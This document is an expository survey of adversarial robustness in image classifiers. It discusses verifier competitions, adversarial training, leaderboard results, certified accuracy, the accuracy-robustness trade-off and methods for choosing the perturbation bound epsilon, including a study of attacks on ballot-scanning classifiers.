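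The competition can't detect every false proof, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems. The organisers reject a proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, bases its claims of robustness on sampling, and its developer says they aren't guaranteed. The organisers still counted 204 of these claims as solved problems.

The vision transformer results raise a similar doubt. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. On the CIFAR-100 networks, however, ACT found only 35 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 127, and it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but few counterexamples remained that could have exposed a false proof, because the designers had removed the images on which PGD succeeded.

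Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check. Users would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than a verifier.

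## How robust are current models, and what does robustness cost?

The most robust model on the standard CIFAR-10 test classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker may change every colour value by up to ε = 8/255. In 2017, a network by Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% at the same ε, against a weaker attack. Researchers made most of this progress by training networks on attacked images.

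### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to lower its average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause in the ε-ball around each image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where y is the correct label of x. Each training step has two parts. With θ fixed, PGD searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The training program then keeps that perturbation and changes θ to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the cost of a step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step.

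For the linear classifier with weights of ±0.01, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. At ε = 8/255, the worst-case perturbation lowers the image's score from 0.5 to −0.46, so training treats the image as misclassified. A weight is worth keeping only if the average signal in its input value is larger than ε. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the weights on weaker signals, even if those signals help classify clean images.

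In a deep network, PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so training can leave weaknesses that a stronger attack finds.

### Results on the public leaderboard

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with that of ordinary models. The table's last two columns give the average gap in percentage points, first to an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture and then to the best ordinary model.

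| Test | Models | Average clean / robust accuracy | Most robust model, clean / robust | Gap, same architecture | Gap, best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% / 53.4% | 93.6% / 75.3% | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% / 76.4% | 95.5% / 87.3% | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% / 32.1% | 75.1% / 44.8% | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% / 46.7% | 78.8% / 62.1% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

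The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, so they are upper bounds. Robust accuracy also falls quickly as the task gets harder. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and ε as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten, and the best model there fails on more than half of the attacked images.

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the two often differ in architecture and training data. Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, but exact matches exist for only 90 of the models, including ten on CIFAR-100. Bunzel also gives a CIFAR-100 gap of 17.5 points that includes approximate matches. That figure is probably too high, because the baseline for the most robust CIFAR-100 model works out at 95.34%, which is the substitute architecture's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks of a similar type reach about 81% on CIFAR-100.

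According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The leaderboard may therefore miss stronger recent models.

### Would larger models solve the problem?

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether more computation would close the gap between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For training images of perfect quality, one formula is

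loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains however large they get.

The fit showed that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. With the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters reached a robust accuracy of 71.6%, about one percentage point higher. The paper's largest network, trained on 500 million images, set a record of 73.71%. MeanSparse, a method for modifying a network after training, has since raised the record to 75.28% on a network of the same architecture.

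The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. To see why, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had got wrong, and on average they got about 64% right. If people also recognised all 7,371 images the network got right, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the answers of the three people and GPT-4 to judge which attacked images no longer showed their original class, and classed 727 as invalid for this reason. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and human accuracy would be 96.46%.

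The agreement between the two estimates of 90% is weaker evidence than it seems. The human estimate depends on three people from the research team, who saw perturbations designed to fool a network rather than a person. The other estimate extrapolates from training runs of around 10²¹ arithmetic operations to about 10³⁰, which would take 25,000 modern graphics processors about 3,000 years. The invalid images show that a robust accuracy of 100% is the wrong target at this ε, but they account for only about a quarter of the network's errors. People could usually still classify the other 1,902 misclassified images correctly.

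Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose an explanation for those remaining errors. They repeatedly started from random noise and changed it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 to 20. If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, every picture of a dog is close to it.

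Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where this number of dimensions was lower, but even the most robust networks were far above the figure for photographs. The comparison is somewhat unfair because people still see a cat when every pixel changes slightly. The set of images people would call a cat therefore also extends in all 3,072 directions, though perhaps only a short way in most of them.

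The geometric argument also doesn't explain why adversarial perturbations are so small. Salvatore and colleagues calculate that, in a simplified model, the squared distance from a random point to such a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region gains dimensions. Even the smaller figure is an L2 distance of about 7, four times the length of the longest perturbation that an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows.

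### How much can researchers certify?

Certified accuracies are much lower than robust accuracies estimated with attacks, at least for comparable values of ε, and one implies little about the other. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a small CIFAR-10 network that kept 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. A verifier given 1,000 seconds per image certified none of the first ten images.

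Their method, AD-CERT, uses that network as a teacher for a second one, the student. The training loss has two parts. The first helps accuracy by rewarding the student for giving the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones. The second makes the student easy to verify by penalising it when interval bounds can't prove that the correct class scores highest.

The student's certified accuracy was 35.8%, less than a percentage point below its accuracy under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, so it is known to within a point. But the student's clean accuracy was only 53.7%, compared with 73.6% for the teacher.

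LipNeXt, a 1-Lipschitz network by Hu and colleagues, gives certificates under L2. SortNet, an earlier network, is 1-Lipschitz under L∞. HyCAS, introduced in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026), combines layers with bounded Lipschitz constants with random noise in the input and inside the network.

| Images | Norm and ε | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
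|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet | L∞ 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | L2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | L2 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
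| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | HyCAS | 85.4% | 56.7% |
| ImageNet | L2 1 | HyCAS | 69.2% | 41.1% |
| Chest X-rays | L2 0.5 | HyCAS | 81.6% | 61.9% |
| Chest X-rays | L2 1 | HyCAS | 71.7% | 41.4% |

The high LipNeXt figures apply to very small perturbations. An L2 limit of 36/255 is too small for an attacker to change every value of a CIFAR-10 image by one 8-bit step, while an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows a change of eight steps to every value. At 8/255 under L∞, the highest certified accuracy in the table is 40.4%, while the best model on RobustBench keeps 75.3% accuracy under attack. Nobody knows how much of that 75.3% a better verifier could certify.

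The HyCAS results need more caution. Dhar and colleagues base a certificate on the claim that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, but they also write that a block of the network can multiply the constant by up to 2. Ten such blocks in a row would then have a bound of 1,024, which would shrink the certified radii by a factor of 512.

Randomized smoothing alone can't account for all the results either. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, it can certify a radius of at most about 0.95, but Dhar and colleagues report that some CIFAR-10 images are certified at a radius of 2 with the same σ. A hospital shouldn't treat the chest X-ray figures as guarantees until someone has confirmed the bound.

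Dhar and colleagues also attacked their HyCAS X-ray classifier with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 under L∞. It kept 86.9% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for a network with standard adversarial training. HyCAS draws new noise inside the network on every run, so part of this advantage may come from AutoAttack missing perturbations that would fool the classifier.

### Beyond classifying whole images

A car or a surgeon often needs to know where something is in an image, which segmentation networks show by labelling every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) certifies how many of those labels an attacker could change. For a perturbation of a given size, the network's Lipschitz constant limits the total movement of its output, which the attacker has to divide among the pixels. If each of 100 pixels has a certified radius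 of 0.01, changing all their labels takes a perturbation of at least √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. The method sorts the pixels from least to most robust and counts how many the attacker could change with a perturbation of a given size.

On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the network was guaranteed to label at least 81.8% of pixels correctly under any L2 perturbation of up to 0.1. This took about 0.1 seconds per image. Smoothing certified 83.1% of pixels but took about a minute per image.

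The results were much worse for polyps, growths in the bowel that doctors look for with a camera. At ε = 0.1, Massena and colleagues could guarantee only that the network would miss at most 61.2% of polyp pixels. At ε = 0.3, the bound rose to 87.1%. These figures include pixels that the network misses without an attack, and a real attack may do less damage than the bound allows. But a surgeon can't rely on a guarantee this weak, and ε = 0.1 covers only tiny changes to the image. Spread evenly over a 1,024 by 1,024 colour image, a change of that size is about a seventieth of one 8-bit step per value.

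Transformers do well against attacks but are hard to certify. The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison is a transformer, Swin-L. In the 2026 competition, verifiers had difficulty with vision transformers far smaller than that. Smoothing also works on large transformers, as in Li's study of language models, because it needs only their predictions.

Certificates for image classifiers don't carry over to the object detectors in cars, because a detector's certificate has to cover the position of each box as well as its label. Massena and colleagues cite two approaches to certifying detectors. A 2020 method treats the box coordinates as numbers to predict and smooths them by taking the median over noisy copies of the image. A 2024 method uses interval bounds on how much a predicted box overlaps the true one.

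### Robustness under one norm may not carry over

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) attacked ten CIFAR-10 models from the L∞ leaderboard under L1 and L2 as well. Their robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points below their L∞ result when averaged over the norms, and 23.5 points below it under each model's worst norm, which was consistently L1.

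This is unsurprising, because training only inside an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 excludes large changes to a single colour value, even though such changes count as small under L1.

The size of the drop depends on the limit chosen for each norm, and there is no neutral way to match limits across norms. Talluri used L1 limits from 1 to 10, and a limit of 10 lets an attacker switch ten colour values fully on or off. The figure of 23.5 points therefore applies only to the limits tested. Still, a high L∞ score clearly doesn't justify claiming that a model is robust to small changes in general. Talluri also cites an earlier benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below that of random guessing.

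### Lost clean accuracy is a safety cost

Bunzel describes lower clean accuracy as a business cost, because mistakes annoy users and can reduce revenue. In a safety-critical system, the same mistakes can injure people. Missing a pedestrian is equally dangerous whether the image was attacked or ordinary, and a system normally processes far more ordinary images.

The CIFAR-10 figures give a rough idea of when robustness is worth its cost. The most robust model makes errors on 6.4% of clean images and 24.7% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model makes errors on only 0.5% of clean images, but suppose every attack on it succeeds. If attackers perturb a share q of all images, the two error rates are

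robust model: 6.4% + 18.3% × q
ordinary model: 0.5% + 99.5% × q.

The two models make equally many mistakes at q = 7.3%. If attacks are rarer than that, the robust model makes more mistakes overall. Compared with an ordinary network of similar architecture, which has 95.3% clean accuracy, the break-even point is about 2.3%. On ImageNet, where the best ordinary model reaches 91.0%, the break-even point is about 16%.

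This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they aren't. An attacker can choose the moment when a mistake does the most damage, so a robust model may be worth having even if attacks are much rarer. On the other hand, the rest of the system may catch an attack, in which case giving up clean accuracy brings little benefit. A safety assessment has to estimate both effects, because robust accuracy alone doesn't measure either.

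Training for a larger ε usually lowers clean accuracy more. Hu and colleagues trained the same ImageNet architecture for two L2 radii, and its clean accuracy was 57.0% with a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% with a radius of 1.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

In a 2019 theoretical analysis cited by Bunzel, Tsipras and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is inherent and not a result of poor training. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose each of 3,072 input values is on average 0.02 above a midpoint in class A and 0.02 below it in class B, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.3. Any single value barely helps to tell the classes apart, but a classifier that adds up all the values is right 99.99% of the time.

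An attacker with ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) can shift every value past the midpoint, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to about 2%. A robust classifier has to ignore these values. If the only other evidence is a feature that withstands the attack and predicts the correct label 95% of the time, the robust classifier's clean accuracy will be five points lower, however well it is trained.

Others argue that the conflict disappears under reasonable assumptions. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn by trial and error, such as programs that play video games. The attacker changes what the agent observes but not the true state of the game. Li and colleagues prove that if the best action is the same for the altered observation as for the true one, the policy that performs best without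 an attack also performs best under attack. A perfect agent would therefore not have to sacrifice ordinary performance for robustness.

Li and colleagues argue that ordinary agents are fragile because training minimises the average error in their estimates of how good each action is. An agent can have a low average error and still be badly wrong at a few observations, which an attacker can look for. They therefore train agents to reduce the largest error instead, and report gains in both ordinary and robust performance.

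The two results are compatible because they make opposite assumptions about whether a perturbation can change the evidence in an input. In the example with 3,072 faint values, the perturbation does change the evidence, making an input from class A look like a typical input from class B. Li and colleagues exclude such cases, arguing that they are very rare in complex tasks. Their theorem also concerns the best possible policy and doesn't show that a real network can learn it from limited data.

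For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that missing information explains some of the network's failures, but not most of them. In the 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set, the perturbation removed or replaced the evidence for the correct class. People could still correctly classify most of the images that fooled the network.

More training data can also raise clean and certified accuracy together. When Hu and colleagues added synthetic images to the training data of a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt network, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.0% to 88.2% and its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 73.2% to 79.2%. At least part of the accuracy usually lost to robust training is therefore due to limited data.

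No one has yet eliminated the loss in practice. In Bunzel's comparison, only two robust models beat the ordinary models they were matched with, each by 0.4 points. One was matched with a model whose architecture was only similar, and the other with a model trained using an older recipe.

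## How should epsilon be chosen?

A model that is robust at ε = 2/255 may fail at 8/255, and training for the larger value usually lowers clean accuracy. Developers have to choose ε for three purposes. The training ε limits the perturbations added to images during training. The test ε limits the perturbations in the attacks or proofs that evaluate the finished model. The required ε is the size of the largest perturbation the system must withstand to count as acceptably safe.

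Of the three values of ε, only the required ε depends on the conditions in which the system will work. Developers can set the training ε to whatever value produces the best model. The test ε has to be at least as large as the required ε and use the same norm, or part of the requirement goes untested.

Many papers use the same ε for training and testing, but the best values can differ. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, fix the test ε first and then tune the training ε along with the model's other settings. The training ε also has limits unrelated to safety. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that ordinary adversarial training on MNIST digits stops making progress when ε exceeds about 0.35.

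A test at one ε is weak evidence of robustness at larger values. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at ε = 0.3, and its accuracy under attack dropped sharply just above that value. If a hazard analysis later raised the requirement from 0.3 to 0.35, the old test result would not show that the network met it. Testing at several values avoids this problem.

### Benchmark convention

Most researchers reuse the ε from earlier work, which for CIFAR-10 under L∞ is 8/255. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested at this value in 2017. They wanted the ε-ball to capture which images look alike, but they give no reason in their main text for choosing 8/255 instead of 6/255 or 12/255. Croce and colleagues later took the ε values for RobustBench from the literature.

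A shared epsilon lets researchers compare models from different laboratories, but it isn't based on any particular system. Images from a car's camera differ from those in CIFAR-10, and nobody derived 8/255 from the disturbances that can affect a camera.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) concludes that the conventional epsilon of 8/255 is unrealistically strong. In its experiments, even simple detectors recognise AutoAttack's perturbations at 8/255 almost perfectly, and detection gets easier as image resolution rises. Other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. If a system has no detector, an easily detected perturbation does as much damage as a subtle one, so the paper's conclusion holds only if the system runs a detector and the attacker hasn't designed the perturbation to evade it.

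### Sensor precision

Goodfellow and colleagues give a physical reason for a minimum ε. An 8-bit image discards all differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to differences that small.

In a stored 8-bit image, the smallest change to a colour value is one step, so an L∞ limit below 1/255 allows no perturbation. But the light reaching the camera can change by less than a step, and rounding can enlarge that change. For example, brightnesses of 99.4 and 99.6 steps are stored as 99 and 100. The smallest ε that covers rounding is therefore 1/255.

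There is little case for letting a safety-critical model fail at ε = 1/255, but ordinary networks often do. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, with a perturbation of one step in pixel value. Passing at this ε shows only that a model tolerates rounding, and dirt, glare and attackers can all change an image by much more.

For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues base ε on the precision the task needs instead of the precision of the sensor. Nearly every pixel in these images is either ink or blank paper, so they expect a classifier to handle changes within a range of width 0.5, and they note that people can still read such digits. A range of that width allows a change of 0.25 in either direction, so ε = 0.25, or 64 steps on an 8-bit scale. The same reasoning would fail for a medical scan, where a slight difference in grey may be the only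 sign of a tumour.

### Human perception

If nobody can see a perturbation, it can't have changed what the image shows, and no human will intervene. Many researchers therefore look for the largest ε at which people don't notice the perturbation.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked an ImageNet classifier with epsilon set from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 pixel scale. At the highest values, their one-step attack made images unrecognisable even to people. They kept epsilon to 16 or less in later experiments because they judged that people would see such changes as slight noise, if at all. They did not test this with viewers.

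*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) showed 36 people 31 pairs of original and perturbed images side by side and asked them to rate the difference as 1 (imperceptible), 2 (perceptible but not annoying) or 3 (annoying). The average rating was below 2 for limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, and above 2.5 for 16 and 32. An average between 1 and 2 can still include ratings from viewers who noticed the change, so the study doesn't show that 8 steps are invisible.

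Other researchers regard 8/255 as plainly visible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people tried to spot perturbed images. The survey's example of a highly perturbed image was at 8/255, and its example of a hard one to spot was at 1/255. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, measured distortion with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The average was 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. *RAID* avoids calling any of these perturbations imperceptible.

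The disagreement arises partly because L∞ is a poor measure of visibility. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) estimated by eye when perturbations become visible. The L∞ threshold was about 15 for an attack that changes every value equally and about 100 for one that distributes the change unevenly, because a few large changes can be inconspicuous if the rest are small.

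Epsilon would be a more meaningful limit if the distance it bounds better reflected how visible a change is. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested LPIPS, which compares two images by how differently a neural network responds to them. In an experiment on which differences people could just notice, LPIPS distances based on AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with human judgements. Even an untrained network matched those judgements better than L2 did. But certifying robustness within an LPIPS ball is harder, because the proof must also account for the network that defines the distance.

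### Six experts and a ballot

Perception matters most when an attack depends on a person not noticing it. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) studies such an attack on classifiers that use small greyscale images of the bubbles on a paper ballot to decide whether the voter has filled them in. The attacker controls a ballot printer and adds noise to a candidate's empty bubble so that the classifier counts it as marked. The noise must be faint enough that a voter who looks at the ballot doesn't suspect anything.

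No convention existed for these images, so the researchers printed ballots with six noise levels for each of six attacks and showed them to six US election-security experts. By majority vote, the panel chose the levels to treat as imperceptible:

| Allowed change | Limit chosen |
|---|---|
| Every pixel, L∞ | 16/255 |
| L2 length | 2 |
| L1 size | 20 |
| Any change to a limited number of pixels | 1 pixel |
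| Limited change to 20 pixels | 64/255 each |

The L∞ limit depends strongly on how many pixels the attack can change. The panel accepted 64/255 when the attack could change 20 of the 2,000 pixels, but only 16/255 when it could change all of them.

The choice fits the threat because the judges looked at printed paper, as a voter would. It also shows that a visibility limit from one setting doesn't carry over to another. The viewers in the pose study found 16 steps clearly visible, but they compared photographs side by side, and a voter has no clean ballot for comparison. The panel had only six people, and experts may notice more or less than voters do. The next L∞ level the panel saw was 32/255, so its true limit could lie between 16/255 and 32/255.

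Many systems have to withstand changes that a human would notice, so visibility is the wrong criterion for choosing epsilon. No one inspects each frame from a car's camera before the car acts on it, so a change that a human would see at once can still cause a crash.

### Distance between classes

Another way to choose ε is to ask how much robustness the data allow. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Then the balls of radius r around them don't overlap, so a classifier can give every point in each ball the correct label. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls such data r-separated and proves that there is a perfectly accurate classifier with robustness up to r.

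The proof constructs the classifier, which measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and predicts the class with the smallest distance. For an unperturbed input, the distance to its own class is 0 and the distance to every other class is at least 2r. After a perturbation shorter than r, the distance to its own class is still less than r and the distance to every other class is still more than r, so the prediction stays the same.

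Yang and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ distance between images of different classes in four image collections. The table gives that distance for each collection, along with the ε they treat as typical. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Images | Typical ε | Smallest distance within training set | Half that distance (r) | Smallest distance from test to training set |
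|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

r is larger than the typical ε in every case. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, not the data.

In their 2022 study of random corruptions, Siedel and colleagues used r as the test value for ε. For CIFAR-10, this is 0.106 (27/255), half the smallest distance between classes. They added random noise up to this limit to each test image and measured the drop in accuracy as a share of the classifier's clean accuracy. A classifier could in principle avoid this drop entirely, so they can interpret any drop as a shortcoming of the classifier.

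The separation was a poor guide to training, however. Siedel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with random noise of different sizes, 20 networks for each size:

| Noise limit in training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise up to 27/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7% | 59.3% |
| 0.01 (2.5/255) | 91.9% | 67.5% |
| 0.07 (18/255) | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| 0.106 (27/255) | 86.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.15 (38/255) | 82.0% | 84.2% |

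The highest accuracy in the experiment, 91.96%, came from networks trained with noise up to 0.02, less than a fifth of r, and tested with noise up to 0.01. But on a simple data set with two input values, the best training limit was nearly twice r. The gain over ordinary training on CIFAR-10 is too small to be statistically significant, so the experiment mainly shows that training at r reduces accuracy.

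All of these figures are for random noise, and no known CIFAR-10 network comes close to adversarial robustness at 27/255. The existence proof doesn't help developers build one, because its classifier needs the distance to every possible member of each class, and developers have only a sample of each class.

### Why a sample overstates the separation

The smallest distance in a sample can shrink but not increase as the sample grows, because each new image may be closer to another class than any earlier image was. The measured r is therefore an upper bound on the true r.

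Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with class A spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and class B from 0.5 to 1. The classes touch, so the true separation is zero. But in a sample of 100 examples from each class, the smallest distance between examples of different classes is typically about 0.01. A developer who relied on this sample would wrongly conclude that a classifier can be robust up to 0.005 without losing accuracy.

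The error shrinks much more slowly for images. If the images in two touching classes vary in 20 independent directions, halving the smallest measured distance takes roughly a thousand times as many images. The measured gap can therefore be wide even in a very large collection, although the classes touch.

The measurements by Yang and colleagues are consistent with this effect. There are fewer test-training pairs than training-training pairs, and in all four datasets the smallest test-training distance is larger than the smallest training-training distance. A few images can also change the separation considerably. SVHN originally contained the same image under two different labels, which made the separation zero. Yang and colleagues removed both copies and one very noisy image from the 73,257 training images, and r rose to 12/255.

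Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all inputs that can occur, while their measurements cover only the images collected. They argue that images close to another class must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. This argument is reasonable for predicting benchmark accuracy but gives weaker support for a safety requirement, because people who assemble benchmarks tend to leave out ambiguous images that a car's camera would still capture.

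### Allowing for a few inputs near the boundary

Requiring complete separation is too strict, because a single ambiguous image can reduce r to zero. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, use the margin rate, Φ(r), which tolerates exceptions. For two-class problems, they define it as the probability that an input lies within distance r of a point that the classifier with the lowest possible error labels differently from the input.

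Suppose a designer will accept a loss of τ, for example 1%, and picks a radius r with Φ(r) ≤ τ. The theorem guarantees that

- the most robust classifier at radius r has an ordinary error rate at most τ above the lowest possible one;
- the most accurate classifier has a robust error rate at most τ above the lowest possible one;
- if every input has only one correct label, these two classifiers disagree on at most a share τ of inputs.

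If 1% of inputs lie within 4/255 of the boundary and 10% lie within 8/255, then requiring robustness at 4/255 lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. At 8/255, the theorem guarantees only that accuracy falls by at most ten points.

This follows because the most accurate classifier makes a robust error only where it is already wrong or where the input lies near its boundary, and inputs near the boundary add at most τ to its ordinary error rate. The most robust classifier has a robust error rate no higher than the most accurate classifier's, and its own ordinary error rate can't exceed its robust one.

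Setting epsilon slightly above the safe radius can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose half of all inputs are one image from class A, the other half are one image from class B, and the two images are 0.2 apart. At a radius just under 0.1, a classifier can be correct and robust on both. At a radius just above 0.1, the balls of that radius around the two images overlap, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 50%. A classifier that labels everything A also reaches 50%, so training only for robust accuracy may produce that classifier instead of one that labels both images correctly. Chowdhury and Urner prove that for some problems, at any radius above the safe one, the most accurate classifier and the most robust classifier disagree on half of all inputs.

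Nobody knows the best possible classifier for photographs, so nobody can calculate Φ exactly. The theorem is more useful as a reason not to round ε up "to be safe".

Chowdhury and Urner also argue against using the same ε for every input. A stop sign that fills the image can undergo a large change and still be a stop sign, while a distant one covers only a few pixels. They propose giving each training example a radius of at most half its distance to the nearest example with a different label, so that balls around examples with different labels never overlap. One ambiguous image then no longer shrinks ε for all the others. But the distances are measured only within a sample, so each radius may be too large.

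### When a larger epsilon makes the model wrong

Robustness to a perturbation is desirable only if the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. Mądry and colleagues point out that epsilon also has an absolute limit. If every pixel can change by more than 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can label every perturbed image correctly.

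Even with ε well below 0.5, a perturbation can change which digit an image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for small changes that do this without changing the model's prediction. Their program took an MNIST digit and looked for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then made the original as similar to that image as ε allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand within the same limits.

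Forty people then labelled the results. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

| L∞ limit | Program | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People gave unmodified digits their original labels almost without exception, so the perturbations caused these changes.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 images made by the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched the human labels on only about 60%. On the images edited by hand, they matched on 12%, which is no better than guessing. The certificate was mathematically correct, but the chosen ε was too large, so the proof covered images that had become different digits.

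Training for robustness made this failure more common. Among the program's images at ε = 0.3 that people had relabeled, an ordinary network agreed with the people on 33%, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on none. These percentages come from only a few dozen images, but every robust model tested did worse than the ordinary one. Even training at ε below 0.1 had some of this effect. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

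People saw a different digit in these results after a change of only 0.3, even though the class separation r of MNIST is 0.369. Both can be true because the altered digits don't belong to MNIST. A classifier can be accurate and robust up to 0.369 on MNIST images, but it would mislabel many digits that people can read. We therefore can't use the distance between the images in a collection to find where the meaning of an image changes.

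Tramèr and colleagues cite similar findings for photographs. Changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images, and changes of 32/255 can turn one class into another. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. Even at 8/255, about 7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images in a study by Bartoldson and colleagues no longer showed their original class.

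Adjusting ε can't fully solve this problem. In one ImageNet example, a perturbation with an L2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is invisible. A classifier should change its label only for the pineapple, but any L2 limit that allows one perturbation also allows the other. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without such conflicts is as hard as the classification task itself, because a program with that measure could label any image by finding the nearest labelled one.

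### A target attack success rate

Gerlach and colleagues wanted a procedure to replace the arbitrary values that researchers had used for tables of data, such as credit applications. They choose ε so that attacks succeed on 10% of the inputs that an ordinary model classifies correctly. The success rate at a given ε is

1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy.

Their program trains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, without any protection against attacks. It starts with a guess at ε, calculates the success rate, and adjusts ε until the rate is close to 10%. A solver determines whether a successful perturbation exists for each input, so the rate doesn't depend on how effective a particular attack method is. They chose a low target because systems that detect suspicious inputs are likely to catch larger perturbations.

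The resulting L∞ limits ranged from 0.00015 for a dataset of card payments used for fraud detection to 0.06 for a dataset of German credit applications. The largest limit was about 400 times the smallest, so a single conventional value would have been far too lenient for one dataset or far too strict for another.

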